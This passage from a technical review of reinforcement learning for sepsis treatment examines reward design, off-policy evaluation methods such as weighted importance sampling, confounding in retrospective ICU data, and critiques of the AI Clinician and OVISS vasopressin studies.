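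*MedGym*'s version of SOFA grades the circulation by vasopressor dose alone, and blood pressure is not among the six measurements that describe a simulated patient. Giving a vasopressor therefore reduces the reward twice, through the score and through λ, while its main benefit, higher blood pressure, is not counted. It can raise the reward overall only by improving oxygen saturation, bilirubin, consciousness or urine output. Oxygen, by contrast, is favored. The original SOFA adjusts for the amount of oxygen the patient breathes, so turning it up does not by itself improve the grade. *MedGym* uses oxygen saturation without this adjustment, because saturation was available more consistently, and lets the policy set the oxygen level. More oxygen therefore raises the saturation and improves the score without a penalty.

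## Retrospective studies of fluid and vasopressor policies

A reward formula defines an algorithm's objective, but researchers need data to find out what the algorithm will recommend and how patients might do if clinicians followed its recommendations. For fluids and vasopressors, nearly all the data come from records of past care, and much of the debate over how to interpret them concerns one policy, the AI Clinician.

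### The AI Clinician and its results

In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) learned a policy from 17,083 admissions to five intensive care units at the Boston hospital whose records make up MIMIC-III. They tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 units across the United States, taken from Philips's eRI research database. All the patients were adults who met the Sepsis-3 criteria. In Boston, 18.9% died within 90 days. The eRI data do not record survival at 90 days, so the study used death in hospital as the outcome there, and the rate was 16.4%.

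Komorowski's group used the usual four-hour windows, 48 variables and 25 treatments, but no neural network. A clustering algorithm sorted the windows into 750 groups with similar measurements, and each group became one state. In four fifths of the Boston records, the group then counted how often patients in a given state who got a given treatment moved to each of the other states, to death or to discharge. If 40 patients in one state got the same treatment and 10 of them went next to a particular state, the estimated chance of that move is 25%. From a table of these chances, a computer can calculate exactly which policy earns the most reward. The reward was +100 for survival and −100 for death. The group left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times, to keep the policy to treatments that doctors use fairly often.

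They also removed patients whose doctors seemed to have withdrawn treatment, meaning those who had received vasopressors, were off them when data collection ended, and died within the next 24 hours. This rule excludes many cases of withdrawn life support, but it would also remove a patient who died because a doctor stopped vasopressors too early.

Clustering gives a different result each time it runs, so they built 500 versions of the model. They kept the policy whose estimated value had the highest lower confidence bound in the remaining fifth of the Boston patients.

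On average, this policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. Patients in eRI received vasopressors 17% of the time, and the policy would have given them 30% of the time. The median estimated value in eRI was 84.5 for the policy and 56.9 for the doctors' treatment, on a scale from −100 to +100. Komorowski and colleagues also found that mortality was lowest when the doses patients received matched the policy's recommendations, and that it rose as doses went further above or below them.

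The policy's estimated value of 84.5 implies that changing only the doses of fluid and vasopressor would have let almost every patient with sepsis leave hospital alive. This assumes that discounting reduces the policy's return by the same proportion as the doctors' return. With 16.4% of patients dying, the doctors' treatment should have an average return of 100 × (0.836 − 0.164) = 67 before discounting, and its estimated value of 56.9 is about 85% of that. With the same reduction, a policy under which nobody died would have a return of about 85.

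Later policies have produced similar figures. Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A value-based deep reinforcement learning model with human expertise*, used a neural network and a reward that includes SOFA. For patients with a SOFA score under 5, they based the value estimates on what doctors had done, since earlier work had found doctors more reliable than the algorithm in mild cases. They estimated survival at 97.81% under their policy and 83.26% under doctors' treatment in MIMIC-III. That would cut deaths from about 17 in 100 patients to 2. In 1,500 eRI patients, chosen for having fewer missing values, estimated survival under the policy was 95.83%.

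### Weighted importance sampling

Nobody had treated a patient according to either policy when the researchers made these estimates. Komorowski's group used weighted importance sampling, which looks for patients whose recorded treatment happens to resemble what the policy would have done, and gives their outcomes more weight. For each patient, the weight is a product over all time windows:

w = [π(a₁|s₁) / μ(a₁|s₁)] × [π(a₂|s₂) / μ(a₂|s₂)] × … × [π(a_T|s_T) / μ(a_T|s_T)]

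Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy chooses treatment a in state s, and μ(a|s) is the probability that doctors choose it, estimated from the records. The value of the policy is then the weighted average of the patients' returns G:

V = (w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + … + w_N G_N) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N)

Ordinary importance sampling divides by the number of patients, N, instead of the sum of the weights. Its estimates are correct on average but can vary widely from sample to sample. Dividing by the sum of the weights keeps the estimate within the range of observed returns but introduces some bias.

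A learned policy normally recommends one treatment in each state, so π is 1 for that treatment and 0 for the other 24. A patient's weight therefore falls to zero if their recorded care departs from the policy even once. If recorded care matches the policy with probability 0.6 in each window, the chance that a patient's care matches over all 18 windows is 0.6¹⁸, or about one in 10,000. The Boston test set of 3,417 patients would most likely contain no such patients, and the whole of eRI would contain about eight.

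Komorowski and colleagues avoided weights of exactly zero by having the policy choose its recommended treatment 99% of the time and spreading the other 1% over the remaining treatments. This doesn't help much. If doctors choose the recommended treatment 60% of the time and a particular alternative 10% of the time, giving that alternative once divides a patient's weight by about 400. The few patients who always received the recommended treatment still account for about 97% of the total weight.

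Actual agreement varies widely across states. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019), a reply to critics, reports that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of the recorded decisions matched the policy's choice. The reply offers this as evidence that the policy avoids rare treatments, but in the other 237 states, nearly a third of the total, 5% or fewer matched. A patient who spends four windows in such states has at most one chance in 160,000 of matching in all four.

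Any error in μ also makes the weights wrong. If the estimated probability of the doctors' choice is 10% too low in each of 18 windows, the patient's weight is nearly seven times too large.

A standard check is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted patients who would give about the same precision:

ESS = (w₁ + … + w_N)² / (w₁² + … + w_N²)

Ten patients with equal weights have an effective sample size of 10. If one has a weight of 91 and the other nine have a weight of 1, the effective size is 1.2, so the estimate is essentially one person's outcome. This can also happen in large databases. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a paper on drugs against blood clots after a stroke, reports an effective size of 93.6 for 44,894 patients. That is 0.21%, while a common rule of thumb is at least 10%. The largest single weight was about 10¹⁵.

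Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, tested how much such estimates can be trusted in sepsis. Their co-authors included Komorowski and two others who worked on the AI Clinician. The team used 19,275 patients from MIMIC-III and a reward based only on survival. They randomly split the data into training and test sets 50 times, learning a policy each time. The unweighted estimates varied by many orders of magnitude more than the ±100 that any policy could earn. The learned policy appeared to do better than doctors under one weighted method, but not under another that used no model of the patients. The researchers found it hard to draw definite conclusions even when comparing the learned policy with random treatment or no treatment.

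### Why giving no drugs scored well

As a check of this kind, Komorowski's group estimated the value of a policy that never gives fluid or vasopressors in their AI Clinician study. In most of the 500 models, this policy scored higher than the doctors' treatment. In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) doubted that an evaluation that rates withholding both treatments above real care could be trusted to rate other policies.

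Komorowski and colleagues replied that when the method evaluates the zero-drug policy, it discards patients who received any drug, leaving only the healthiest. This is surely right. Suppose that 80 of 100 patients are mildly ill and 5% of them die, while 20 are severely ill and 60% of them die. Overall mortality is 16%. If only mildly ill patients happen to match a policy throughout, weighted importance sampling estimates the policy's mortality at 5%, even if the policy would change nobody's outcome. With unlimited data, some severely ill patients would also match and their enormous weights would correct the estimate, but a finite sample may contain no such patients.

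The AI Clinician's developers denied that the same bias explains its score. They argued that a strong bias towards untreated patients would have produced a policy of no treatment, whereas theirs gives more vasopressor than doctors do. They also argued that doctors' treatment is closer to zero drugs than their policy is, yet got the lowest score of the three. The second argument fails because doctors' treatment matches the records by definition, so its evaluation counts all patients equally, including those who died, and it can't gain from selective matching. A policy can also gain without recommending zero drugs if it is easier to match in patients who were going to survive, and about two thirds of the patients in both databases never received a vasopressor.

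The first argument is stronger but only partly right. Jeter and colleagues suggest that importance sampling led the policy to avoid treating very sick patients, but the policy was learned from the table of transitions, and importance sampling was used only afterwards, to choose among the 500 versions. The bias therefore affects the policy's apparent quality much more than its recommendations.

Jeter and colleagues also built their own version, using one-hour windows and data from 5,366 patients who had all received both fluids and vasopressors. Mortality in this group was 40%. The best learned policy had an estimated value of about 40, which they equated with a mortality of 30%. They then plotted its recommendations for one patient and found that it advised no treatment for hours while mean arterial pressure was well below 65 mm Hg. They attributed this partly to the reward, which does not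 increase when blood pressure is maintained and so does not directly link low pressure to vasopressors.

Komorowski and colleagues objected that the reproduction was a different model, trained on a fraction of their patients, and that one example proves little. The patient was also unusual, since the doctors had themselves tolerated a blood pressure of about 50 for over ten hours with little extra vasopressor. They defended the reward by arguing that patients care about survival, and cited trials in which better blood pressure, urine output or oxygenation did not improve survival. They agreed that the AI Clinician was far from ready for bedside use. The reproduction shows that a policy can leave dangerously low blood pressure untreated and still get a high estimated value, which is reason enough to inspect individual recommendations, but it does not establish that the original policy did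 so.

### Estimates that rely on a model

Other evaluation methods don't need patients who match the policy throughout. Fitted Q-evaluation is a common one. It resembles Q-learning, except that the value of the next state comes from the treatment the policy would give there instead of the best available treatment. Researchers repeatedly fit a model, often a neural network, so that

Q(s, a) ≈ r + γ · Q(s′, π(s′))

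where π(s′) is the policy's treatment in the next state. They then average Q(s, π(s)) over the patients' first windows to get the value of the policy. Every recorded window contributes, so the estimate is much steadier than one from importance sampling. But like Q-learning, it tends to overestimate treatments that doctors rarely give to such patients.

Gottesman and colleagues estimated the value of their policy with a transition model learned from the training data, an approach with the same weakness. With their discount factor of 0.95 and an average of 13 windows per patient, a value of 50 corresponds to no deaths. Their estimate was around 70, which would require every patient to survive and leave intensive care in about half the usual time.

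Jeter and colleagues had asked for evidence that the AI Clinician's transition table fits the data. Komorowski and colleagues used the table to simulate 2.5 million patients treated under the doctors' policy, and got a mortality of 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the data. A table of transition counts almost automatically reproduces the average mortality of the records it came from, as long as the simulated doctors choose treatments as the real ones did. The match is therefore weak evidence of what would happen under other treatments.

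Doubly robust methods use importance weights to correct a model's errors. Riachi and colleagues point out that these methods still depend on the effective sample size, and Gottesman's group found that the model's optimism carried over into the combined estimate. In the stroke data of *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, a doubly robust estimate and fitted Q-evaluation differed by 0.055 under the standard reward, above the 0.02 set as acceptable. After the reward was adjusted for confounding, they differed by 0.007. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, treats such agreement as a useful diagnostic but not proof, because the estimators share the same assumptions about the records. For example, if nobody charted the ashen skin that led a doctor to start norepinephrine, every method will misjudge norepinephrine in the same direction.

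### Judging a policy by its own reward

All these estimates measure performance on the chosen reward. A policy trained to maximise a mixture of SOFA, lactate and survival will usually score higher than doctors on that mixture, because doctors were pursuing other goals. The higher score may come from fewer deaths or from quicker improvement in laboratory values, and the total does not show which.

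Wu and colleagues derived survival from the return instead of estimating it separately, and their results show how uncertain this conversion can be. One network trained on 45 variables has a return of 20.17 and a survival rate of 88.33%. The same type of network trained on 37 variables has almost the same return, 20.20, but a survival rate of 93.59%. A third network has a higher return than either, 21.52, but a survival rate of only 89.35%. The conversion therefore seems to depend on the set of variables as well as the return. The difference in survival between the first two networks is more than a third of the whole claimed gain over doctors, which is about 14.5 percentage points.

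In the records, patients with a high estimated return tend to survive, largely because they were less ill. Any use of this relationship to convert a new policy's estimated return into a survival rate assumes that a treatment which raises the estimated return improves survival as much as being less ill does.

When the reward is for survival alone, as in the AI Clinician, a higher estimated return means better survival if the estimate is right, but a policy can still do well for poor reasons. Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, studied ICU-Sepsis, a public simulator that other researchers had built from about 17,000 MIMIC-III patients following the AI Clinician's design. In a simulator, the chance of survival under any policy can be computed exactly, without estimation error. Gross trained a policy that reached the highest possible survival,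 then removed the inputs one at a time to see which ones affected its choices. The policy relied mainly on the doses the patient had already received, and much less on how the patient's condition was developing. Such a policy might fail badly in a hospital where doctors start from different doses, and this risk can't be detected from its survival rate in the simulator.

### Why patients did best at matching doses

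Comparing the doses patients received with the doses the policy recommended appears to avoid these problems, because it uses observed deaths and no importance weights. In the AI Clinician study, patients received close to the recommended vasopressor dose 58% of the time and close to the recommended fluid rate 36% of the time. When the vasopressor dose differed, it was lower than recommended in 75% of cases. Mortality was lowest where doctors followed the policy, as would be expected if the policy were right.

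The same pattern appears with a useless policy, such as one that always recommends no vasopressor. The gap between the recommended dose and the dose given then equals the dose given. Doctors give the highest doses to the patients in the deepest shock, who die most often, so mortality is lowest at a gap of zero and rises steadily with the gap. A graph of this relationship would seem to show that vasopressors cause death.

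Much of the AI Clinician's agreement with doctors came from windows in which the patient got no vasopressor and the policy recommended none. Patients were off vasopressors 83% of the time, and the policy recommended none 70% of the time, so the two must have coincided at zero at least 53% of the time. Total agreement was 58%, so these windows made up roughly nine in ten agreements. Low mortality where the policy and doctors agreed therefore mainly reflects patients who were never in shock.

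The researchers used the median of each dose range as the recommended dose, so very large doses could never match the policy's recommendation. A patient who received several times the median of the top range counts as overdosed even if the policy also chose that range. These are some of the sickest patients in the data. Patients who received much less than recommended may also be unusual, for example because a doctor knew of heart failure and held back fluid. If extreme doses mark unusual patients, one would therefore expect high mortality on both sides of the graph, whether or not the doses do harm.

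The graphs also average the difference between the given and recommended doses over the whole stay. Komorowski and colleagues conceded that a patient who got a litre too much fluid and later a litre too little would count as having followed the policy perfectly. When they added up the absolute differences instead, the results changed.

Jeter and colleagues noticed that the curves differ between databases. In MIMIC-III, patients given 1.2 litres less fluid than recommended had nearly double the mortality, while in eRI there was no visible difference. Komorowski and colleagues attributed part of this to noise, since the MIMIC-III test set was more than 20 times smaller, and part to real uncertainty about whether restricting fluid is harmful. Both explanations may be true, but if so, the fluid graph is weak evidence for any particular dose. Adjusting for recorded severity would help somewhat,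 but it wouldn't account for doctors' unrecorded reasons for giving an unusual dose.

### Too little treatment for the sickest

Gottesman and colleagues found that the policies they trained tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with very high SOFA scores, because the records held many deaths under aggressive treatment and no similar untreated patients for comparison. Riachi and colleagues describe the same tendency in the 2017 policy of Raghu and colleagues, and attribute it to the SOFA part of the reward, which lowers the return of severely ill patients however well doctors treat them. But Gottesman's group rewarded survival alone, so removing SOFA from the reward would not fix the problem, which comes mainly from which patients get treated in the records.

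Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, similarly found that confounding by indication biased learned policies against aggressive treatment. They developed a method to reduce this bias. Their system offers several reasonable treatments with a measure of confidence and marks those that were rare in the data.

The AI Clinician may have recommended too much vasopressor. Other researchers rebuilt its model from MIMIC-III and found that some of the high doses it recommended might be based on very few patients. The model also predicted that some patients would leave intensive care within four hours of a large vasopressor dose, which is implausible. One likely cause is that the records end at most 48 hours after the onset of sepsis. If a patient is still on norepinephrine when the record ends and goes home three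 weeks later, the data show the patient going straight from norepinephrine to discharge.

Small choices in preparing the data can also change the recommendations. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients' measurements into 100 clusters and learned a policy, then repeated the procedure four times with different random starts. The new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 clusters, agreement with the first policy fell to 14%. The reward, data and algorithm were the same every time. In the same study, a policy that controlled only ventilation chose it far more often than doctors did, apparently because it was the only treatment available. The excess disappeared when the policy could also choose fluids and vasopressors.

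In early 2019, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues set out in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* how researchers should handle such problems when learning from patient records. Komorowski and two of his AI Clinician co-authors, Faisal and Celi, helped write both the critique and the guidelines, so the dispute with Jeter's group was more about how much these weaknesses undermine the result than whether they exist.

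### When the state already includes the treatment's effect

Taking the state and the action from the same four-hour window creates a less obvious flaw. Jeter and colleagues point out that if a patient's blood pressure collapses and a vasopressor restores it within the window, the average pressure may be normal. The algorithm is then trained on a record of a vasopressor given to a patient with normal blood pressure.

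Suppose the window runs from noon to four. Mean arterial pressure is 75 mm Hg for the first hour, 50 for half an hour until a nurse starts norepinephrine, 60 for the next half hour, and 78 from two o'clock on. The average over the window is 71.5. A doctor deciding at half past one saw a pressure of 50 and could not have known the average, which depends on the drug's later effect. If the patient survives, the algorithm learns that norepinephrine is good for patients with a pressure of 71.5. A policy used live at noon would need measurements from the next four hours to determine the patient's state.

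In 2026, Shengpu Tang's group at Emory University reported that in about 80% of the papers they examined, the state summarises data from after the action it is supposed to explain. The records also date a blood test from when the sample was taken, though doctors see the result later. The AI Clinician team had tested for this related problem by shifting the slower laboratory results in eRI by four hours, and the policy's estimated value hardly changed, at 85.1. But they did not shift blood pressure, which responds to vasopressors within minutes.

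The flaw is worse when the reward comes from a severity score, because the algorithm then credits a change to the wrong decision. For example, a patient with a mean pressure of 62 and a lactate of 4 mmol/L gets no vasopressor in the first window. Early in the second, a nurse starts low-dose norepinephrine. In that window, the circulation part of SOFA rises from 1 point to 3 and lactate falls to 3. The reward for the first window depends on the change from the first window to the second. Under the formula of Raghu and colleagues, it is −0.25 for SOFA and +1.52 for lactate, or +1.27 in total. The algorithm credits this reward to withholding the vasopressor in the first window, even though norepinephrine lowered the lactate.

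With the heavier SOFA weight that Wang and colleagues use, the same two changes add up to −0.48, and the reward penalizes withholding the drug for points that were added by starting it. In both cases the total over the stay is unaffected, so the return can look reasonable despite the error. A reward based only on survival avoids this error because it doesn't include such changes, but the states still mix the patient's condition before treatment with the response to it. This mixing also makes doctors' choices look more predictable than they were, because a SOFA score that already includes points for norepinephrine reveals what the doctor chose. Researchers use predictions of those choices to calculate importance weights.

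The remedy is to build the state only from measurements made before the treatment decision, and to calculate any intermediate reward by comparing measurements from before and after it. In the example above, norepinephrine would then receive the +1.27. If the windows are long, the state may be a few hours out of date. Shorter windows reduce this delay and make it less likely that a treatment and its effects fall in the same window. Sun and Tang (2026), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, compared the usual four-hour step with other lengths. Results varied with the set-up, but policies with one- or two-hour steps were the best and most stable overall when the researchers used one fixed model of the doctors' behaviour.

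Shorter windows still impose a regular timetable on decisions that doctors make in response to events. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, a study of simulated patients, found that policies trained on such a timetable adapted poorly when the time between decisions varied. The usual retrospective evaluation could not reveal this problem because the researchers had cut the test data into the same regular windows.

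## A multi-hospital study of when to start vasopressin

The AI Clinician was hard to evaluate partly because doctors' treatment rarely matches a policy with 25 options for long. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) reduced the choice to two options, starting vasopressin now or not, for patients in septic shock who are already on norepinephrine. OVISS is probably the strongest retrospective study of a learned policy in sepsis. Its authors tested the policy in three outside datasets and ran several checks for confounding.

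Doctors have little firm guidance on when to start vasopressin. Guidelines suggest adding it when the norepinephrine dose reaches about 0.25 to 0.50 µg/kg/min, according to *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, a 2026 review. When OVISS appeared, no randomised trial had established the best dose or time to start.

### One decision an hour

The algorithm learned from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals. Kalimouttou's group set aside another 628 patients from the same hospitals for internal validation. They then tested the policy on 10,217 patients from 227 other American hospitals: 3,056 in MIMIC-IV, 910 in eICU and 6,251 from the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center (UPMC). In these three datasets, 41% of patients died in hospital.

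Each record starts an hour after the onset of shock and moves in one-hour steps. It ends when the patient has been off norepinephrine for 12 hours, dies in or leaves intensive care, or reaches 120 hours. The state combines facts from admission, such as age and other illnesses, with 14 hourly variables that include blood pressure, lactate, SOFA and norepinephrine dose. Hourly steps mix cause and effect less than four-hour windows do, but some mixing remains because the researchers averaged repeated measurements within each hour.

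The researchers trained the policy by fitted Q-iteration, a form of Q-learning that refits the Q function to all the records on every pass. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, an appraisal on a website that reviews intensive care research, criticizes the lack of a penalty for choosing treatments that doctors never gave to patients in a similar state. This risk is smaller with two options than with 25, but the records may include few mildly ill patients who received vasopressin.

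There is also some doubt about whether all these patients had septic shock. The Sepsis-3 definition requires a lactate above 2 mmol/L, yet the median lactate at onset was 1.8 or 1.9 in every dataset except UPMC, where it was 2.8. In MIMIC-IV, 9% of patients were ever on a ventilator, compared with 75% at UPMC, probably partly because of how the data were extracted. In *ABC'S of AI*, a guide to appraising such studies that uses OVISS as its example, Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026) argue that septic shock cannot be reliably identified by these criteria in either MIMIC-IV or eICU.

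### Vasopressin for nearly everyone

The policy recommended vasopressin for almost three times as many patients as doctors gave it to. The table compares the policy with doctors' practice in the outside datasets, including the median hour in which doctors started vasopressin and the policy would have started it.

| | Clinicians | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
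| Norepinephrine dose (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Hours since onset of shock | 5 | 4 |
| SOFA | 9 | 7 |
| Lactate (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

These medians describe different groups of patients. The clinicians' column covers the 3,186 patients whom doctors judged to need a second drug, and the policy's column covers 8,884, most of whom never got one. Even if the policy had started vasopressin in the same 3,186 patients at the same times, adding thousands of milder cases would have lowered its median dose, SOFA and lactate. So the table is good evidence that the policy uses vasopressin more widely, but weaker evidence that it would treat a given patient much sooner. In MIMIC-IV, where doctors used vasopressin most, the policy's median start was an hour later than theirs.

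Practice varied widely between hospitals. Doctors started vasopressin in 47% of patients in MIMIC-IV, 24% at UPMC and 20% in eICU, while the policy recommended it for 87% to 89% in all three. The median norepinephrine dose at which doctors added it also varied, from 0.14 µg/kg/min in the California hospitals to 0.6 at UPMC. The algorithm learned from the California doctors, who added vasopressin at low norepinephrine doses when they used it at all. This may partly explain why it recommends starting vasopressin at low norepinephrine doses elsewhere. It can't explain why the algorithm recommends vasopressin for so many patients, since only a quarter of the California patients received it.

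### What the policy earned points for

Kalimouttou and colleagues describe the reward as a weighted combination of in-hospital death and changes in lactate, mean arterial pressure, SOFA and norepinephrine dose. The Bottom Line lists the weights:

- −20 for death, applied to the last hour of the record
- +1 for each hour survived
- +3 if SOFA falls over the next six hours
- +1 if lactate falls over the next six hours
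- +1 if mean arterial pressure is below 65 mm Hg and rises to at least 65 over the next four hours
- +1 if the norepinephrine dose falls over the next four hours

Vasopressin raises blood pressure, which lets the nurse turn norepinephrine down. Two of the six reward terms can therefore improve whether or not the patient is better off. SOFA, which has the largest weight of the four measurements, can also improve because it counts norepinephrine but not vasopressin.

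For example, a patient might have a mean pressure of 62 on norepinephrine at 0.12 µg/kg/min. A doctor adds vasopressin, and within an hour the pressure is 66 and the norepinephrine dose is 0.08. The circulation part of SOFA falls from 4 points to 3 because the dose is now below 0.1. If nothing else changes, the reward for the hour in which vasopressin was started includes 3 points for SOFA, 1 for pressure and 1 for norepinephrine. These 5 points equal a quarter of the penalty for death, so on these terms alone, replacing some norepinephrine with vasopressin counts as much as lowering the risk of death by 25 percentage points.

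However, the time windows overlap, so the same fall in SOFA also counts for each of the five hours before vasopressin started, and the pressure and norepinephrine changes each count for three earlier hours. Over the whole record this one event earns 26 points, more than the penalty for death, and 21 of them go to hours in which the patient was not yet on vasopressin. The Bottom Line objects more generally that Q-learning already takes later hours into account, so a reward that looks several hours ahead counts some gains twice. In this example the double counting gives credit to waiting. The reward is therefore badly matched to the decision, but the formula alone doesn't show that it pushed the policy towards vasopressin.

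Patients earn a point for each hour survived, but only until the record ends, so a patient who dies after a long stay can score higher than one who leaves intensive care early. None of the listed terms adds points for leaving alive. The Bottom Line notes that, counting only the survival and death terms, a patient who goes to a ward after 24 hours scores the same as one who dies in intensive care after 44, because death subtracts 20 points. A patient who dies at 120 hours scores 100. With discounting at 0.99 an hour, that patient scores 64 and the one who left after 24 hours scores 21.

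Murray and colleagues similarly warn that small rewards repeated every hour can add up to more than the penalty for a patient's death. They recommend repeating the analysis with weights that prevent this, which would show whether the projected benefit depends on the smaller rewards.

### Estimates of benefit

Kalimouttou's group first compared the policy with doctors' treatment by weighted importance sampling, which relies on patients whose recorded care resembles the policy. The estimated reward was 31 points higher under the policy (95% confidence interval 15 to 52). In the 628 California patients used for internal validation, it was 15 points higher (−48 to 129). With an interval that wide, the policy could be much better or much worse than doctors' treatment, and the small sample may be the main reason for the width.

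They also evaluated each reward component separately. The difference was 35 for norepinephrine dose, 32 for mean arterial pressure, 29 for in-hospital mortality, 28 for SOFA and 25 for lactate. All five intervals excluded zero, and the one for mortality ran from 27 to 34. If the policy had scored better only by changing blood pressure and drug doses, the mortality component should not have shown a difference in its favour.

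This favours the policy, but it is hard to say by how much. With a penalty of 20 for death and a mortality of 41%, preventing every death would raise the average reward by about 8, so a difference of 29 must include something else, perhaps the hours survived, or use a different scale. The five components are also measured in the same patients. If importance sampling gives extra weight to patients who were going to recover anyway, their lactate, blood pressure and survival will all look good, so five favourable components are much weaker evidence than five independent results would be.

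Among the 2,362 patients for whom the policy recommended vasopressin and doctors also gave it, only 338 (14%) started it in the recommended hour. The Bottom Line adds that doctors' decisions probably vary most in difficult cases, so an evaluation that favours agreement is least informative about the patients for whom advice would be most useful.

The second analysis used deaths instead of rewards. The researchers marked each hour of each stay as concordant if the doctor's action matched the policy's, and estimated the odds of death in hospital by logistic regression. To adjust for differences between patients, they weighted each record by the inverse of the probability of the treatment the patient received. If patients in a given condition had a 20% chance of getting vasopressin, one who got it would count five times. The weights can adjust for norepinephrine dose, lactate and any other variable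 in the model, including changes over time.

Concordant care had an adjusted odds ratio for death of 0.81 (interval 0.73 to 0.91). As a rough guide, that reduction in odds would lower a mortality of 41% to about 36%. Concordant care was also associated with much lower odds of needing dialysis or similar kidney support (0.47, 0.46 to 0.49), but not with any difference in the odds of mechanical ventilation (1.00, 0.96 to 1.04).

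At least 56% of patients never got vasopressin although the policy recommended it, so much of the comparison is between patients who received the drug and patients who did not. Such frequent disagreement between the policy and clinicians can produce very large weights, so the researchers capped them. Because capping introduces its own bias, reviewers at The Bottom Line asked how many patients it affected.

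The policy also did better than three simple rules: start vasopressin when lactate exceeds 4 mmol/L, when norepinephrine exceeds 0.7 µg/kg/min, or when pressure is still below 65 mm Hg more than 12 hours after onset. Following any of these rules was associated with higher odds of death. Murray and colleagues object that all three start the drug later than current guidance suggests, and propose thresholds of 2 mmol/L, 0.25 µg/kg/min and six hours. Without a comparison against these earlier thresholds, nobody can tell whether the 14 variables and the learning algorithm add anything to a simple instruction to start earlier.

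### Could sicker patients explain the result?

A doctor may have delayed vasopressin for reasons that also affected survival. The records did not capture the source of the infection or how soon surgeons drained it, and Murray and colleagues add antibiotics and other vasopressors to the list. Kalimouttou's group used an E-value to ask how strong such an unmeasured factor would have to be. The method, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017, starts from the risk ratio R, inverted if necessary so that it is above 1:

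E = R + √(R × (R − 1))

When deaths are common, the square root of an odds ratio reasonably approximates the risk ratio. For 0.81 this gives 0.90, so R is 1/0.90 = 1.11 and E is 1.46, which matches the paper. An unmeasured factor could explain the whole association if it had a risk ratio of at least 1.46 both with death and with care that differed from the policy. For the upper end of the confidence interval, 0.91, E is 1.27, so a factor of that strength could make the result statistically non-significant.

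The paper describes the necessary factor as one that increases both mortality and adherence to the policy, but such a factor would hide a benefit. A factor that created a false benefit would have to raise mortality and be more common among patients whose care departed from the policy. A late operation on an abscess might be one example.

How reassuring 1.46 is depends on which factors the study did not measure. Suppose 30% of patients with discordant care and 20% of those with concordant care had an infection that surgeons could not control, and that this raised the risk of death by 50%. This alone would produce an apparent risk ratio of 1.10/1.15, or 0.96, which is less than half of the reported effect on a logarithmic scale. One such factor could not explain the whole effect, but two or three together could. This seems quite possible in intensive care, where doctors act on much that nobody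 charts.

The second check used negative controls, which are comparisons that should show no effect. If one does show an effect, the method is finding associations that treatment did not cause. The researchers used a negative outcome, whether death fell in an odd or an even time block, and found no association (odds ratio 1.17, 0.94 to 1.44). But sicker patients are no more likely to die in an odd block than in an even one, so this test would miss even severe confounding by illness. It mainly guards against errors in how the analysis handles time.

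As a negative exposure, the researchers used a policy of starting vasopressin in everyone two hours after the onset of shock. It had no significant association with mortality either (odds ratio 1.10, 0.94 to 1.30). This is a puzzling choice of control, because if early vasopressin saves lives, starting it at two hours should help at least some patients. The interval excludes 0.81, the odds ratio for treatment that matched the learned rule. If the estimate is right, any benefit in OVISS comes from choosing the right patients and moments, and the study gives little support to starting everyone early. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the intensive care doctor Natalie Achamallah nonetheless takes OVISS as evidence that outcomes are better when vasopressin starts earlier, though she says it does not establish that the algorithm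 decides better than clinicians.

Adding hospital and intensive care unit characteristics brought the UPMC odds ratio to 0.87, with an interval of 0.75 to 1.01. Kalimouttou and colleagues call this consistent with the main result. The direction is the same, but the interval now includes 1, the value for no effect.

The researchers also repeated the analysis in restricted groups. One included only patients who received vasopressin and for whom the policy recommended it, so the comparison concerned when the drug was started, not whether it was given. Results were similar to the main analysis, which is perhaps the study's best evidence that the main result reflects more than which patients got the drug. Among patients whose doctors started vasopressin within 12 hours, however, following the policy's exact timing made no detectable difference. This group includes more than half of all treated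 patients, since the median start was five hours after onset.

### Small changes to the design

The association with mortality was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used equal reward weights or two-hour steps. It was also not significant when they lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95 (odds ratio 0.91, interval 0.79 to 1.11).

The main result holds only for one particular combination of weights, step length and discounting, and nobody has shown that this combination reflects patients' interests better than the alternatives. Vasopressin's effect on a patient does not depend on how a researcher divides up the record, although longer steps do lose information about a decision in which an hour or two may matter. The non-significant results are also not evidence of harm.

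Accounts of the equal-weights test differ. Kalimouttou and colleagues write that every component received the same weight, which would have made death count no more than any other component. Murray and colleagues accordingly object that the test made mortality even less important. The Bottom Line interprets the change as applying only to the other components, so that death kept its penalty and the main change was to the extra weight on SOFA. If that is right, the result is more fragile than it looks, because a modest change to the weight on a surrogate was enough to make it disappear.

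Murray and colleagues would also like to see discount factors of 0.5 to 0.7, because they think every value tested, from 0.90 to 0.99, puts heavy emphasis on long-term outcomes. But with hourly steps, a death 24 hours away keeps 79% of its weight at 0.99, 29% at 0.95 and only 8% at 0.90. The weaker association at 0.95 therefore already shows what happens when outcomes over the next day get less weight.

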